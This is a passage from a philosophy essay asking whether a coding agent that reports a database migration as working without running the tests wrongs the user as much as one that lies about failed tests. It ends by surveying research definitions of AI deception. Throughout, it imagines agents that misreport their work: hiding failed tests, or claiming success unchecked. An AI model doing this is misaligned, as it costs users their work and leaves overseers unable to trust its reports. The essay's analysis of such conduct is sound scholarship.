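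Accuracy takes effort, which Williams calls an investigative investment, and one person can do it on another's behalf. In his view, a conscientious speaker whom others trust checks his belief "to a reasonable degree" before he passes it on. The user wants the same from a coding agent. She gave it the migration so that she wouldn't have to investigate the database herself.

Williams treats Accuracy as a virtue because people have to resist their own wishes to achieve it. He thinks people easily go from enjoying the thought that something is true to believing it, and that an accurate person also resists the temptation to be lazy about checking. For example, a contractor who wants to go home has a motive to decide that the migration is probably fine.

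Kant would ask whether this contractor had lied to himself. Williams thinks that a self-deceived person fails at least as much by being a careless victim as by being an insincere deceiver. Similarly, when there are con men about, it is probably more important to make people careful than to reform the con men. So we can criticise the optimistic agent for believing something on too little evidence without deciding whether some part of it knew better.

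Williams also gives a reason to doubt that this agent is fully sincere. He points out that many of a person's thoughts are guesses or wishes that have never quite become beliefs. When asked about one, the person has to decide what they are prepared to assert, partly by considering their reasons. If the agent had considered its reasons, it would have noticed that it had only a general expectation about migrations and no information about this one. Perhaps nobody can sincerely make an unqualified assertion without taking at least that much care.

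Hawley (2015), in the philosophy blog post *Featured Philosop-her*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what makes people untrustworthy. Some are scheming manipulators. Others are terribly nice but can't say no, so they take on too much and do a slapdash job. Still others may be just as nice but overestimate their abilities and disappoint people later. Hawley thinks that people can be untrustworthy in what they tell us in similar ways. In *How To Be Trustworthy* (2020), she later introduced her book on the subject as partly about how tough circumstances can make it difficult to be trustworthy "no matter how well-intentioned we are".

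The agent in version 3 is like the overconfident person Hawley describes. The user would be unwise to give it the next migration, and learning that its report was sincere would hardly reassure her.

An agent can be untrustworthy without having wronged anyone, though. A friend with a poor memory is unreliable about birthdays, but he doesn't wrong people every time he misremembers one. Hawley uses the idea of commitment to explain the wrong. She defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments, and argues that norms of competence as well as sincerity apply to assertions. The agent that said "The migration works" made a commitment to the user about something it had not checked.

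The care entitlement also handles two awkward cases better. In the first, the user would much rather have a report from the superstitious contractor who ran every test than from the cheerful one who ran none, although only the cheerful one believes what he says. In the second, an inspector certifies a lift as safe without visiting the building, and the lift turns out to be sound. The owner who paid for the inspection still has a legitimate complaint. Similarly, a user can have a legitimate complaint about an unchecked report that turned out to be true, because the agent did not do the checking she relied on it to do. The complaint would usually be small, since she has lost nothing.

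### Assertion as a guarantee

The user might reply that she wanted a working database, not sincerity or careful inquiry. Williams himself says that someone who asserts something normally conveys to the hearer that she can rely on its *truth* and act on it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, trusting what someone says involves at least some optimism that the speaker is living up to expectations, for instance by knowing what she says or, more weakly, by telling the truth.

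In *Telling*, a chapter of her book, Hawley argues that listeners are entitled to the truth. On her account, to assert something is both to promise to speak truthfully on a matter and to keep or break that promise. Doing one's best is not enough to keep it, because the promise is to say what is true. So on her view, the agent whose tests passed because of an undetectable fault broke its promise to the user, as the liar did.

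Like Moran's speaker, this agent may be answerable for its report without being to blame. It should tell the user about the fault as soon as it learns of it, and help put things right if it can. Sincerity and care don't explain these duties so easily, because the agent was sincere and careful when it made the report.

Hawley's view can also account for care. If norms of competence apply to making a commitment, a speaker can go wrong by making a promise he is in no position to make, or by breaking a promise. The agent with the faulty tests was entitled to make its promise but broke it through bad luck, while the agent that skipped the tests and was right by chance kept a promise it should not have made.

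Williams resists the comparison with promises. He says promises protect us against people who change their minds, since a man who intends to help you move house on Saturday can decide not to. Nobody can decide to stop believing that a database works, so a person who relies on an assertion doesn't need this protection. This is true, but a plumber's promise that the boiler will work also protects the householder against the plumber's mistakes, and the user wants the same protection against her agent's mistakes.

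Williams also doubts that there is a rule against asserting what one does not know. Someone who reasonably but wrongly thinks he knows something can't sensibly be blamed for saying it. Defenders of the rule can reply that the speaker broke it blamelessly, but Williams wants to know what breaking it then amounts to. A reasonable answer seems to be that the speaker has a duty to correct the mistake and help repair the damage. Williams comes close to accepting this when he discusses someone who says "I give you my word". When what the speaker says is false, Williams thinks an apology or compensation is certainly in order if he was insincere, probably if he was careless, and "possibly if he was merely wrong". He adds that plain assertions often have some of the same consequences.

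So the truth entitlement seems to describe what a speaker should put right, but it is less convincing as an account of when he has wronged someone. The user would be surprised to hear that an agent had wronged her if it had checked everything it reasonably could. If it checked nothing, she would probably think it had wronged her, whatever it believed.

### How much checking is enough?

A listener's entitlement to reasonable care means little unless we can say how much care is reasonable. Williams derives the duty to check from the circumstances in which people trust one another, not from the nature of assertion, so how much a speaker has to check should vary with those circumstances.

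How much an agent should check depends most obviously on what the user stands to lose. If the database holds a gardening club's mailing list, the agent can reasonably run the existing tests and stop there. If it holds a hospital's prescriptions, the agent should also compare the old records with the new ones, because the tests may not cover everything that matters. An agent that doesn't know what the data are for can ask the user.

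Checking also takes time, and it would be silly to run tests for nine hours to protect someone from losing 20 minutes. But an agent that skips the tests can still give Lord Reid's warning, which takes almost no time, so saving time is seldom a good excuse for giving an unchecked report without it.

One objection is that agents would then add caveats to everything. A user who gets 30 warnings with every report will stop reading them, and she may miss the one that matters. So a careful agent also has to judge which skipped checks matter for what she will do next. If she plans to build on the new tables, she needs to know that nobody tested them, but she probably doesn't need to know that the agent never checked the spelling in the comments.

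This helps with the case from Yang and colleagues in which the agent announced "All tasks complete" although its code never restored missing indexes on some tables. The task required those indexes, and the agent had not tested whether its code could restore them. It had checked something, so it was less careless than an agent that ran no tests, but its report was closer to an unchecked report than to an honest mistake.

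It is less clear how much it matters that the user could have checked for herself. The law may reduce what a careless contractor has to pay for that reason, but this doesn't justify his checking less. People delegate work partly so that they don't have to inspect it, and if the user has to repeat every check, the agent's investigation has saved her no work. Her ability to check matters more when she and the agent both know that they have the same evidence, for example because she is watching the test results appear on her screen. A remark like "Looks good" is then a comment on what they can both see. The agent owes her more care about things only it is likely to notice, such as a table it deleted halfway through the job.

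### Warnings

If the words "This assistant can make mistakes" appear under every message the agent sends, its provider might say that the user has no right to expect much.

Warnings can shift responsibility. In an example Berstler takes from Scanlon, Pam runs a dangerous building project and puts up signs everywhere to warn people off. Gertrude ignores the signs, walks onto the site and breaks her leg. Plausibly, Gertrude is responsible for her injury and Pam has done nothing wrong, whereas Pam would have been at fault without the signs.

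The notice under the agent's messages is much less useful than Pam's signs. Gertrude could keep safe by walking round the site, but the notice doesn't show the user which of the agent's reports are unsafe. It is more like a sign at the city limits warning that some of the ground in the city is dangerous. The user could heed it only by checking everything the agent tells her, and then she might as well not have asked.

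The notice also warns her mainly about honest mistakes. A patient whose surgeon tells her that operations can go wrong learns that a careful surgeon may still fail, but she hasn't agreed to let him operate without washing his hands. Similarly, a user who reads that an assistant can make mistakes will expect it to get some things wrong despite trying to get them right. The notice weakens any guarantee of truth, so she has less to complain about in version 4. But it doesn't warn her that the agent may report success without looking, let alone after watching the tests fail.

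A user does not lose her entitlement to care just by knowing that the agent often skips its tests. Nickel gives the example of Professor Zorn, who writes long, helpful comments on her students' essays, though everyone knows that almost none of them read the comments. One student, Sam, thinks professors ought to write such comments and would resent getting his essay back without any. His expectation is about what Zorn should do, so it doesn't depend on what most students do with her comments. Chung similarly trusts the honest hotel owner while knowing that most hotel owners' posts are unreliable. Likewise, a user may predict that her agent will skip the tests and still be right to demand that it run them. If she builds on its report anyway, she may be imprudent, and perhaps she should bear part of the loss, but the agent still failed to do what it owed her.

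Pam's case would also look different if she could have filled the hole in a minute but put up signs because that was less trouble. A company is in a similar position if it knows that its agent reports success without running the available tests, and could fix this but prints a notice instead. Berstler imagines a further case in which Pam knows Gertrude is contrary and puts up the signs to lure her onto the site. Gertrude may still be partly responsible for her broken leg, but that doesn't excuse Pam at all. The company has no such plan, so the comparison shows only that a warning doesn't automatically excuse the person who gives it.

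A warning does lower the care a user is entitled to expect when it identifies what nobody has checked, such as "This tool writes code but cannot run it." A user who has read that notice should take "The migration works" to mean that the agent has written something it expects to work, and she can run the tests or accept the risk. She is also entitled to expect less care if she asks for a quick guess. The disclaimer in *Hedley Byrne* was effective partly because it came with the reply that the advertising agency relied on.

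If a general notice conflicts with a specific report, the user can reasonably rely on the report. When an agent that can run tests writes "All 212 tests pass", it tells her she doesn't have to worry about that result, and the notice about mistakes underneath gives her no reason to think it never ran them.

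## Does an unchecked report wrong the user as much as a lie?

Suppose a user finds out that her agent told her "The migration works" without running the tests. She may feel that it might as well have lied to her. Someone who agrees with her could argue as follows:

1. A lie wrongs the user because it breaches an entitlement that the speaker invited her to rely on.
2. An unchecked report breaches the same entitlement.
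3. Nothing else about a lie adds to the wrong it does to her.

It follows that an unchecked report wrongs the user as much as a lie does. A defender of this argument can admit that the liar is more dishonest, and even a worse agent, because the conclusion is only about what each agent did to the user.

To judge whether an unchecked report wrongs the user as much as a lie, we have to compare cases that are otherwise the same. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, notes that medical advice from someone who doesn't care whether it is true is worse than a lie that keeps a surprise party secret, but this doesn't answer the question, because the stakes differ too. Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, a book about when the law may treat ignorant people as if they had known, compares the ignorant person with someone who knew and was otherwise in exactly the same position. Suppose courts could instead convict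 a man of knowingly helping a fraud whenever he was as culpable as the least culpable person who had knowingly helped one. They could then convict a slightly lazy accountant, who could easily be as culpable as a secretary whose domineering boss bullied her into helping. For AI reports, the cases to compare are two agents that send the same sentence about the same broken database to the same user, where one has seen the tests fail and the other has not run them.

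### What "as much" could mean

The user loses a day with either agent, but she would also lose a day with an agent whose faulty tests passed, so the equal loss doesn't show that both agents wrong her equally. The first two premises are about a different kind of equality, which is that both agents violate the same claim she has on them.

An example from Peet shows why even this may not be enough. A train jolts, and a passenger steps on your foot while trying to keep his balance. Peet thinks the passenger has wronged you, though this doesn't reflect badly on him, as it would if he had stepped on your foot to hurt you. You have the same claim against him in both cases, and your foot may hurt just as much, but you would be much angrier if he had done it on purpose.

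He would also owe you a different apology. *What is an excuse* (2018) describes apology as a way of recognising the victim's standing, which the passenger owes you either way. But if he trod on you by accident, he can add that the train jolted, and if he did it on purpose, he has to admit that he meant to. An agent that didn't check would likewise have to tell the user that it never looked, while an agent that lied would have to tell her that it looked and reported the opposite of what it saw.

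A defender therefore needs premise 3 to get from the same claim to the same wrong, and premise 3 isn't obviously true. Millum, writing about parents who lie to their children, identifies four factors that affect how bad a breach of trust is, so two breaches of the same trust need not be equally bad.

### Which entitlement?

Kant and Aquinas would probably reject premise 1, because neither bases the wrong of lying on something that the user in particular can claim. Philosophers who start from trust or reliance mostly accept premise 1, but they disagree about what the entitlement is. *Why Lying is a Greater Wrong than Trickery* quotes Joseph Ellin's suggestion that "to speak at all is virtually to warrant that our words are true". If he is right, a false report breaks the warrant whether the agent lied or just didn't check.

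A critic of premise 2 can reply that the user is entitled only to sincerity. Simpson describes lying as an "insincere invocation of trust", and the agent that assumed its work was probably fine invoked her trust sincerely enough. Chisholm and Feehan would also say that this agent gave her what she had a right to expect. Hinchman and Hawley side with the defender, as does Scanlon if we extend his principle of due care to reports, because they expect a speaker to have grounds for what he says.

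Suppose the critic concedes that the user is entitled to care as well as sincerity. The defender then has a new problem, because the liar breached both entitlements while the optimistic agent breached only the entitlement to care. The liar therefore seems to have wronged the user twice, and premise 3 looks false.

This problem doesn't arise for an agent with no view about the migration. That agent was insincere and careless, and its report was false, so it breached every entitlement that the liar did. The argument is strongest in this case, and anyone who denies that the report wronged the user as much as the lie did has to point to something in the lie besides the breached entitlements.

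In the optimistic agent's case, the defender has to say that sincerity is no use to the user without care. This has some merit, since she would rather hear from the superstitious contractor who ran every test than from the cheerful one who ran none, and perhaps she wanted care all along.

But the superstitious contractor is an unusual case of insincerity, because his report follows the evidence and he withholds nothing the user would want to know. By contrast, the agent that saw the tests fail withheld the one fact that would have kept her from losing the day.

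### What the liar knows

A liar can use what it knows to steer the user. If she asks whether to check the orders table before she starts, an agent that knows the fault is there can tell her not to bother. An agent that never looked might give the same answer, but it can't steer her away from the fault on purpose, because it doesn't know where the fault is.

How much the liar's knowledge matters depends partly on whether we judge a single report or an agent's habit of reporting. Suppose 20 of 100 migrations are broken, and testing catches 19 of them without failing any sound ones. One agent tests every migration but always reports success. Another always reports success without testing. A third tests every migration and honestly reports the results.

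| Agent | Reports of success | Users misled | Chance that a reported success is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, but always reports success | 100 | 20 | 80 in 100 |
| Never tests, always reports success | 100 | 20 | 80 in 100 |
| Tests and reports what it finds | 81 | 1 | 80 in 81, or about 99 per cent |

The honest agent reports success for the 80 sound migrations and for one broken migration that its tests missed. The user who gets the false report is the victim of an honest mistake, and the other 19 affected users learn that their databases are broken before they build anything.

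More generally, if an agent reports success for every sound migration and for a fraction *r* of the broken ones, the chance that a reported success is sound is 80 / (80 + 20*r*). For the honest agent *r* is one in 20. For the other two agents *r* is 1, and the chance stays at 80 per cent, which the user could have assumed before reading the report. She can't learn whether the migration works from a report she would get either way. If she knew how these two agents behaved, she would have no reason to believe one more than the other.

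This helps the defender of the argument, but the two agents treat individual users differently. The first agent lied to the 19 people whose migrations failed the tests. The twentieth user with a broken database also got a false report, but her tests had passed and the agent had no reason to doubt them. The agent tested the other 80 migrations properly and told those users the truth, so they have little to complain about, though they might not like to hear that it would have said the same thing if the tests had failed. The second agent gave all 100 users an unchecked report. Most of them lost nothing and have at most a small complaint.

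Suppose that one of the 19 users whose broken databases the tests can detect will lose a day by building on hers. The liar knows this when it writes to her. The other agent, as far as it can tell, is taking a one-in-five risk that she will lose the day. Over the 100 migrations, both agents can expect their users to lose 20 days in total, but the liar knows exactly who will lose 19 of them, while the other agent imposes a one-in-five risk on every user.

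This is a good reason to doubt premise 3 when we compare single reports. Most people think it is worse to knowingly hurt a particular person than to take a one-in-five chance of hurting her, even if she ends up hurt either way. The user whose agent gave her an unchecked report can reasonably resent the risk it took, but she can't say that it knew she would be hurt.

The size of the gap depends on how often migrations fail. If only one in 100 were broken, an agent that skipped the tests would be taking a very small risk, and it would seem strange to say its report wronged the user as much as a lie. If 80 in 100 were broken, the risk would be high, but an agent that knew this would think its report was probably false, and Carson would already call it a liar.

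Someone choosing an agent for her next 100 migrations is comparing habits of reporting. An agent that lies and an agent that doesn't check will each mislead 20 people, and she has no reason to mind the second less. The argument that the two are equally wrong is therefore more convincing as a judgement about how an agent reports than as a judgement about what it did to one person.

### What the report shows about the agent

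Even if both reports carried the same risk, the user might resent the lie more because of what it showed about the agent. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) distinguishes whether an act is permissible from what it means. Gibbard's review of the book, *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, illustrates this with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires, but for a reason that shows how little he cares about the man.

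Scanlon thinks an agent's reasons seldom affect whether an action is permissible, but do affect its meaning. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer 2010) explains that, for Scanlon, an action's meaning is what the agent's readiness to act on those reasons signifies to the agent and to others. Blame is a response to this meaning. According to *Personal relationships and blame* (2018), Scanlon calls an action blameworthy if it shows something about the agent's attitudes that "impairs the relations that others can have with him or her".

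The defender of premise 3 can use this distinction. Both agents did something impermissible to the user, and for the same reason, since each vouched for a migration without grounds. The lie may mean something worse, and the user can blame the liar more for it without thinking that the liar wronged her more.

Scanlon does allow that an agent's reasons sometimes affect whether an act is permissible. Lillehammer gives the example of a wealthy relative who is generous to a possible heir only because she believes that he cares about her health. The heir's motives matter because it is wrong to take advantage of people's mistakes about one's intentions. The user similarly acts on reports from the liar and the agent with no view because she wrongly thinks that both are trying to tell her how things stand. Scanlon's exception therefore covers both agents, so it does not help explain why a lie would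 be worse.

Lillehammer doubts that an act's permissibility is always independent of its meaning. Suppose you entered a talent competition and the judges turned away from your performance in disgust. Someone tells your friends about it in front of you, simply to humiliate you. The story is true, and your friends would have heard it eventually. Telling it still seems wrong because of the person's motive, and without that motive it would not have been an act of deliberate humiliation.

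Lying may be similar. If the agent didn't believe the migration was broken, its report wouldn't be a lie, so taking away the belief changes the act and not just the motive. A user who says "You lied to me" may then be describing a different wrong from the one she would suffer if the agent had skipped the tests. This is a serious problem for the defender, who needs the attitude to be separable from the wrong. But it doesn't show that the lie is the greater wrong. The humiliation is so bad because of the malice, and an agent can lie without malice. It may have lied just to finish the conversation, much as the other agent skipped the tests to save effort.

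Criminal lawyers face a similar problem with people who deliberately avoid learning that they are committing a crime. Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, describes a common ranking of mental states in which the purpose of causing harm is worst, followed by knowledge, recklessness and negligence. By this ranking, a liar who knows that the user will lose a day is worse than an agent that only risks that loss. But American federal courts treat some deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge.

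In Sarch's example, the chief executive of a car company suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he wants to spend the money on a new headquarters, so he declines and orders them never to mention the subject again. His suspicions are correct. A court could convict him of aiding the fraud as if he had known about it, on the theory that a person who deliberately stays ignorant is as culpable as one who knows.

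On Sarch's account, this kind of ignorance requires that a person seriously suspect the fact and deliberately fail to take reasonable steps to find out. An agent that skips the tests because it is afraid they will fail meets both conditions. It is less clear that an agent does so if it knows only that one migration in five goes wrong. Sarch thinks that a suspicion of 30 or 40 per cent can be enough, and that the threshold may vary with the harm at stake, so one in five might be enough for a hospital's prescriptions but not for a gardening club's mailing list.

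An agent that honestly expects success has no such suspicion. Sarch accepts that this sort of ignorance can be morally objectionable. For example, a host who dislikes a guest with a seafood allergy might, without quite noticing, stop thinking about whether the salad dressing contains seafood, and serve it unchecked. But Sarch counts this as a kind of negligence, and he doubts it could ever be bad enough for the law to treat it as knowledge.

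He doesn't think all deliberate ignorance is as bad as knowledge, either. His thesis, as quoted in Webster's *How to theorise about the criminal law* (2021), applies only where the ignorance involves "a sufficiently culpable breach of the duty to reasonably inform oneself". An agent that skipped a nine-hour test run on a low-risk migration would hardly have committed such a breach.

Yaffe (2018) reaches a stronger conclusion with a simple formal model in which a person is more culpable the less weight he gives to other people's interests. In the model, omitting an inquiry shows "precisely the same degree of disregard" for others as knowingly committing the crime. This holds even if the inquiry would sometimes have missed the incriminating fact, but not if it would sometimes have raised a false alarm, presumably because someone who hears an alarm that is often false still doesn't know that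 anything is wrong.

The tests in the 100-migration example miss one fault in 20 and never fail a sound migration, so Yaffe's result applies to them. If the model is right, an agent that skips these tests shows its user no more consideration than one that runs them and lies. Skipping tests that regularly fail sound work would show less disregard.

This concerns how culpable a person is, and a more culpable wrongdoer may not give the victim a greater complaint. But it weakens the objection that a lie must show a worse attitude to the user. An agent that avoided the tests because it feared what they would show seems to have cared about the user as little as the liar did. The objection is stronger when the agent was lazy or too hopeful.

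### Credibility

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech by people who don't care whether what they say is true and who hide that indifference. The report from an agent with no view about the migration fairly counts as an example. Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because a liar keeps track of the truth to conceal it. Webber argues that lying is worse, based on what listeners can still believe after they catch the speaker.

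Webber distinguishes the assumption that a speaker asserts only what he believes to be true from the assumption that he does not assert what he believes to be false. A listener who catches him in a lie can no longer make either assumption. If she catches him asserting something he had no view about, she has to give up only the first.

She can therefore test him by asking directly whether he believes what he said. If he has no belief, he has to admit it or become a liar, and Webber thinks he has good reason to admit it. Someone who was already lying can answer with another lie.

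Webber's example is a British television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked the former Home Secretary Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times, and Howard never answered yes or no. Viewers could tell that he was trying to suggest something untrue, but also that he wouldn't lie about it, which arguably made his plain statements more credible. Similarly, a user who suspects that her agent didn't check can ask, "Did you run the tests?" An agent that is careless but unwilling to lie will say no.

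This is a real difference between the two agents, but it may not affect how much the user is wronged. Webber's argument is about how harshly a community should treat speakers, given that it needs them as informants. Webber's comparison of lying with misleading does not depend on a lie doing more harm to its victim. A defender of premise 3 can therefore accept the ranking and say that other people have an extra reason to condemn the liar, while the user's own complaint is the same against either agent.

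The two assumptions also seem too few. An agent that assumes its work is probably fine believes what it says, so it violates neither, and by Webber's test its credibility in assertion should be undamaged. But if it never ran a test in the 100-migration example, it would mislead 20 users, as the liar does, and any user who found out would be foolish to keep taking its word. Listeners also have to assume that the speaker has some basis for the belief, and an agent that never checks gives them reason to drop that assumption, however sincere it is.

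The damage from a lie can even be easier to repair. If the lying agent tested all 100 migrations, a user with access to its log can see which 19 failed, though not which broken one passed. An agent that never ran the tests leaves no such record, so somebody has to test all 100.

### Honest mistakes and forgotten tests

The argument for equal wrongs may also prove too much. If the user is entitled to the truth, as Ellin's warrant implies, then an agent that ran faulty tests and believed them breached the same entitlement as the liar. By premise 3 nothing else matters, so its honest mistake wronged her as much as a lie would have. Hardly anyone would accept this. (Hawley, who also thinks that listeners are entitled to the truth, can avoid it by rejecting premise 3.)

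The defender can respond by basing the argument on care, which the agent with the faulty tests did take. But people who find the argument attractive usually imagine an agent that *deliberately* skipped the tests, and a critic will say that whether the agent skipped them deliberately is a fact about its mind. The account was meant to explain the wrong by what happened to the listener, but it would then depend on the speaker's state of mind.

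The defender can reply that choosing not to check is an action, unlike believing the migration is broken. A user can read in the log that the agent had tests available, did not run them, and reported success, without needing to know what it believed about her database.

This reply only partly succeeds, because the log doesn't show why the agent didn't run the tests. Suppose one contractor decides to skip the tests and go home, while another means to run them but takes a phone call and forgets. Both then write "The migration works." Sarch would call the first contractor's ignorance wilful and the second's inadvertent or negligent, though their command logs would look the same.

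If the word "deliberately" matters, it matters because the contractors' states of mind differ. If it doesn't, premise 3 implies that the forgetful contractor, who also failed to take care, wronged the user as much as a liar would have. The user might be furious with him, but few people would think that forgetting to run the tests was as bad as lying about the result.

Philosophers who work on blame for ignorance would also disagree about him. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes one view, volitionism, on which people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they ought to inform themselves better. On a rival view, attributionism, people are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. A volitionist would excuse the contractor if the tests never crossed his mind again. An attributionist would ask whether he would have forgotten them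 if the database had been his own. Both views judge him by his state of mind, but neither considers whether he believed that the migration was broken.

A listener-centred account is compatible with some of this. On that account, the complaint belongs to the user because the speaker owed her something, and whether he breached that duty can still depend on a fact about him. But a defender of the account who admits that deciding not to check is worse than forgetting to check will find it harder to deny that lying is worse still.

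The best answer seems to be that the liar and the contractor who went home both knew, when they wrote their reports, that they lacked the basis the user would assume they had, while the forgetful contractor may have thought he had it. This is close to the American rule that a speaker commits fraud if he knows that he lacks the basis he implies, and it would explain why the user feels that an agent which knowingly reported without looking might as well have lied. It doesn't cover agents that merely forgot, and it makes the speaker's mind matter again, because the wrong depends on his knowing that he lacks a basis for his report. It also doesn't remove the difference between a certain loss and a one-in-five chance of one.

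There is also a practical reason to treat unchecked reports and lies alike. Sarch points out that if ignorance always excused people, they would have an incentive to stay ignorant, and *Beyond Willful Ignorance* makes a similar point about lawyers and accountants whose clients may be committing fraud. A contractor who knew that users forgave unchecked reports more readily than lies would have a reason to avoid any test that might fail. Users therefore have good reason to object as strongly to an unchecked report as to a lie, even if the lie wronged them a little more.

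## Whether an AI can lie to a user or betray a user's trust

A human contractor who writes "The migration works" has beliefs about the database and can compensate the user for a lost day if he is wrong. A coding agent can't compensate anyone, and philosophers disagree about whether it has beliefs. This creates a problem for every account of what is wrong with a false report. Speaker-centred accounts require a speaker that can believe or intend something. Trust-based accounts require someone the user can trust, not merely rely on as she relies on a clock. Accounts based on damaged reliance require neither, but their defenders still have to explain who did the damage.

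### Does an agent have a view to contradict?

Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, argue that a language model can't lie because it can't judge anything to be true. On their account, a person who asserts that it is raining has first judged that it is. Her judgement depends on evidence about the world, such as what she sees out of the window, and on what is already in her mind, such as her preferences and private beliefs. They think ChatGPT has neither, and that it produces statistically likely text that looks like the result of a judgement. They conclude that it can't believe anything, even something false, and so can't lie.

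If they are right, none of the four reports about the migration is a lie, including the one from the agent that saw the tests fail. But Shiffrin counts people as liars if they flatly assert something they have no view about, so a system that never has a view would be lying whenever it spoke. To avoid that conclusion about language models, one has to add that they don't really assert anything either, in which case nobody asserted the false sentence on the user's screen.

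Half of the argument, that an AI cannot check its claims against the world, is weaker for a coding agent than for a chatbot that only writes text. A coding agent can run the tests, and what it does next depends on the results. Those results reach the agent as text, but a human programmer also learns about a database mostly by reading text on a screen. The other half, that the agent has no preferences or private beliefs that it brings to the evidence, is harder to answer.

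*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the practical view that it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a model when this helps explain what it does. People talk about language models this way all the time. But the paper accepts that an agent with no beliefs can't really mislead anyone, and it warns that a model's beliefs are much less stable than a person's or an animal's. Changing the surrounding text can easily change them, and a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part.

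This instability could blur the line between a lie and an honest mistake. Suppose an agent sees three tests fail and keeps working for an hour. To save space, its software replaces the record of that hour with a summary that omits the failures. The agent then reads the summary and reports success. It did see the tests fail, but the text it is now working from doesn't mention them, and it is hard to say whether it still believes anything is wrong. A person who forgot the failures would have lost them through his own memory, whereas the agent lost them because software replaced its record.

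### Definitions that look at what the AI does

Researchers who study deception in AI systems need a definition they can use before anyone settles what a belief is. Some still include the speaker's belief in the definition. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a model deceives if it deliberately tries to create or maintain a belief that it considers false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier research on ape language, counts a system as deceptive only if it misleads another agent while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. Both definitions cover version 1 but not the unchecked reports, because an agent that never ran the tests has no accurate picture to keep private.

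In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward and colleagues say that an agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes that person to believe a false claim that the agent does not itself believe. They define belief and intention by behaviour. Roughly, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and it intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting, meaning that it could just as well have done something else if the outcome had been certain.

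The third condition requires only that the agent doesn't believe the claim, so it covers an agent with no view on whether the claim is true. It also suggests a way to test whether "probably fine" is a belief, which the philosophical definitions of lying leave to intuition. The report can't settle this, because a lying agent would send the same one. But suppose the agent has instructions to delete the old tables once the new ones work. If it deletes them, it is acting as though it had seen the migration succeed. If it keeps them just in case, it did not believe what it told the user, and she can see this in the log.

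The condition about intention is harder to meet. An agent may report success at the end of its work because its training rewarded such endings. If it would write the same sentence to a user who already believed the migration had worked, or when nobody would read it, it didn't write the sentence to make the user believe anything.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception without reference to intention, using a definition borrowed from the study of animal signals. A sender gives a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the receiver's action is reasonable given the belief, the action benefits or could benefit the sender, and the belief doesn't match the sender's own. The last condition is surprising because the definition is supposed to avoid questions about the system's mind. Under it, version 1 is deceptive even if the database turns out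 to be fine, since the user believes the migration works and the agent does not. In version 2 the agent has no belief to compare with the user's, and in version 3 the two beliefs roughly match.

The survey is more relevant to careless reports where it distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a model makes something up because it lacks the information, and from "bullshit", in which it is indifferent to the truth. The survey counts a false statement as deception, whatever the model believed, if the model makes it more often when there is a benefit, repeats it in similar situations, and thereby changes what people believe and do to its own advantage.

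A developer could look for these signs by giving an agent the same hundred migrations under different conditions. If the agent is reliably much more likely to skip the tests and report success when that report earns it a high rating, the habit would be deceptive by the survey's standard. An agent that skipped the tests once and guessed wrong would only have made an error. So a user can't tell from one unchecked report whether the agent deceived her.

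In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) argues that a system capable of deception must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Saying that a system has a goal means only that attributing the goal to it helps predict what it does. Dung then describes each system on five dimensions: how skilful it is, how it learns, how inclined it is to deceive, how explicit its deception is, and how aware it is of its situation. On this account, an agent that reports success without checking and one that hides failed tests could both be capable of deception, and one could be much better at it than the other.

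In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney defines deception without reference to the system's mind. He thinks a statement is deceptive if it tends to move the listener's beliefs away from those she would hold under "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning with all the available relevant information and enough time to think about it. He argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people apply to one another, and he does not intend the definition as an account of ordinary human deception.

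His test sorts the four reports much as an entitlement to reasonable care does, if test results count as available when the agent could have got them by running a command. If the user had seen those results, she would not have believed the reports in versions 1, 2 and 3. In version 4 all the available information supported the report, because nobody could reasonably have detected the fault. But if only information that already exists counts as available, the results of tests that were never run don't count, and the agent that skipped them has an excuse.

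### The trouble with honest errors

Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a draft, objects that definitions like Tarsney's and Dung's catch people who are merely wrong. Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so on Monday she tells John that they must hurry to their Tuesday seminar. He laughs at her, and because she hates being laughed at, she shows him the phone and convinces him. Mary has plainly made a mistake and not deceived anybody. But she moved John away from what he would have believed with a calendar in front of him, and his false belief served her goal of escaping mockery. (Thormann grants that neither definition was written to cover a case like this.)

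Thormann therefore reintroduces the speaker's mind, but in a much weaker sense. A "generalised belief" is any state whose function is to guide behaviour so that it succeeds if the world is as the state represents it, and a "generalised desire" is a state that directs behaviour towards a result. A thermostat has both to a small degree, since it registers one temperature, aims at another and acts on the difference, but a table has neither because it can't vary what it does. A system deceives strategically if it has a generalised belief that a claim is false, and causes someone to believe the claim because it has a generalised desire for her to believe it.

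This avoids most of the dispute with Giannakidou and Mari, because nobody needs to think that a thermostat makes judgements about truth. It also excludes learned reflexes. An opossum that feigns death by reflex isn't trying to make a predator believe anything, and Thormann treats a chatbot's flattery the same way if it is just a product of training. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) argues that deception doesn't require intention even in people. Animals and plants deceive without intentions, so human behaviour too is deceptive if its *function* is to mislead. On that view, an agent whose training favoured confident endings because people believed them could deceive by reflex.

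Mary's case doesn't quite support as much as Thormann needs it to. She checked her phone, as a careful person would to find out the date, so she is like the agent whose faulty tests passed. Her case is a good reason not to count honest mistakes as deception, but it is no reason to excuse someone who says it is Tuesday without checking anything. Thormann's definition excuses that person too, unless he thinks it is some other day.

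The table below assumes that the agent sent each report to make the user believe it and that it gains something if she does.

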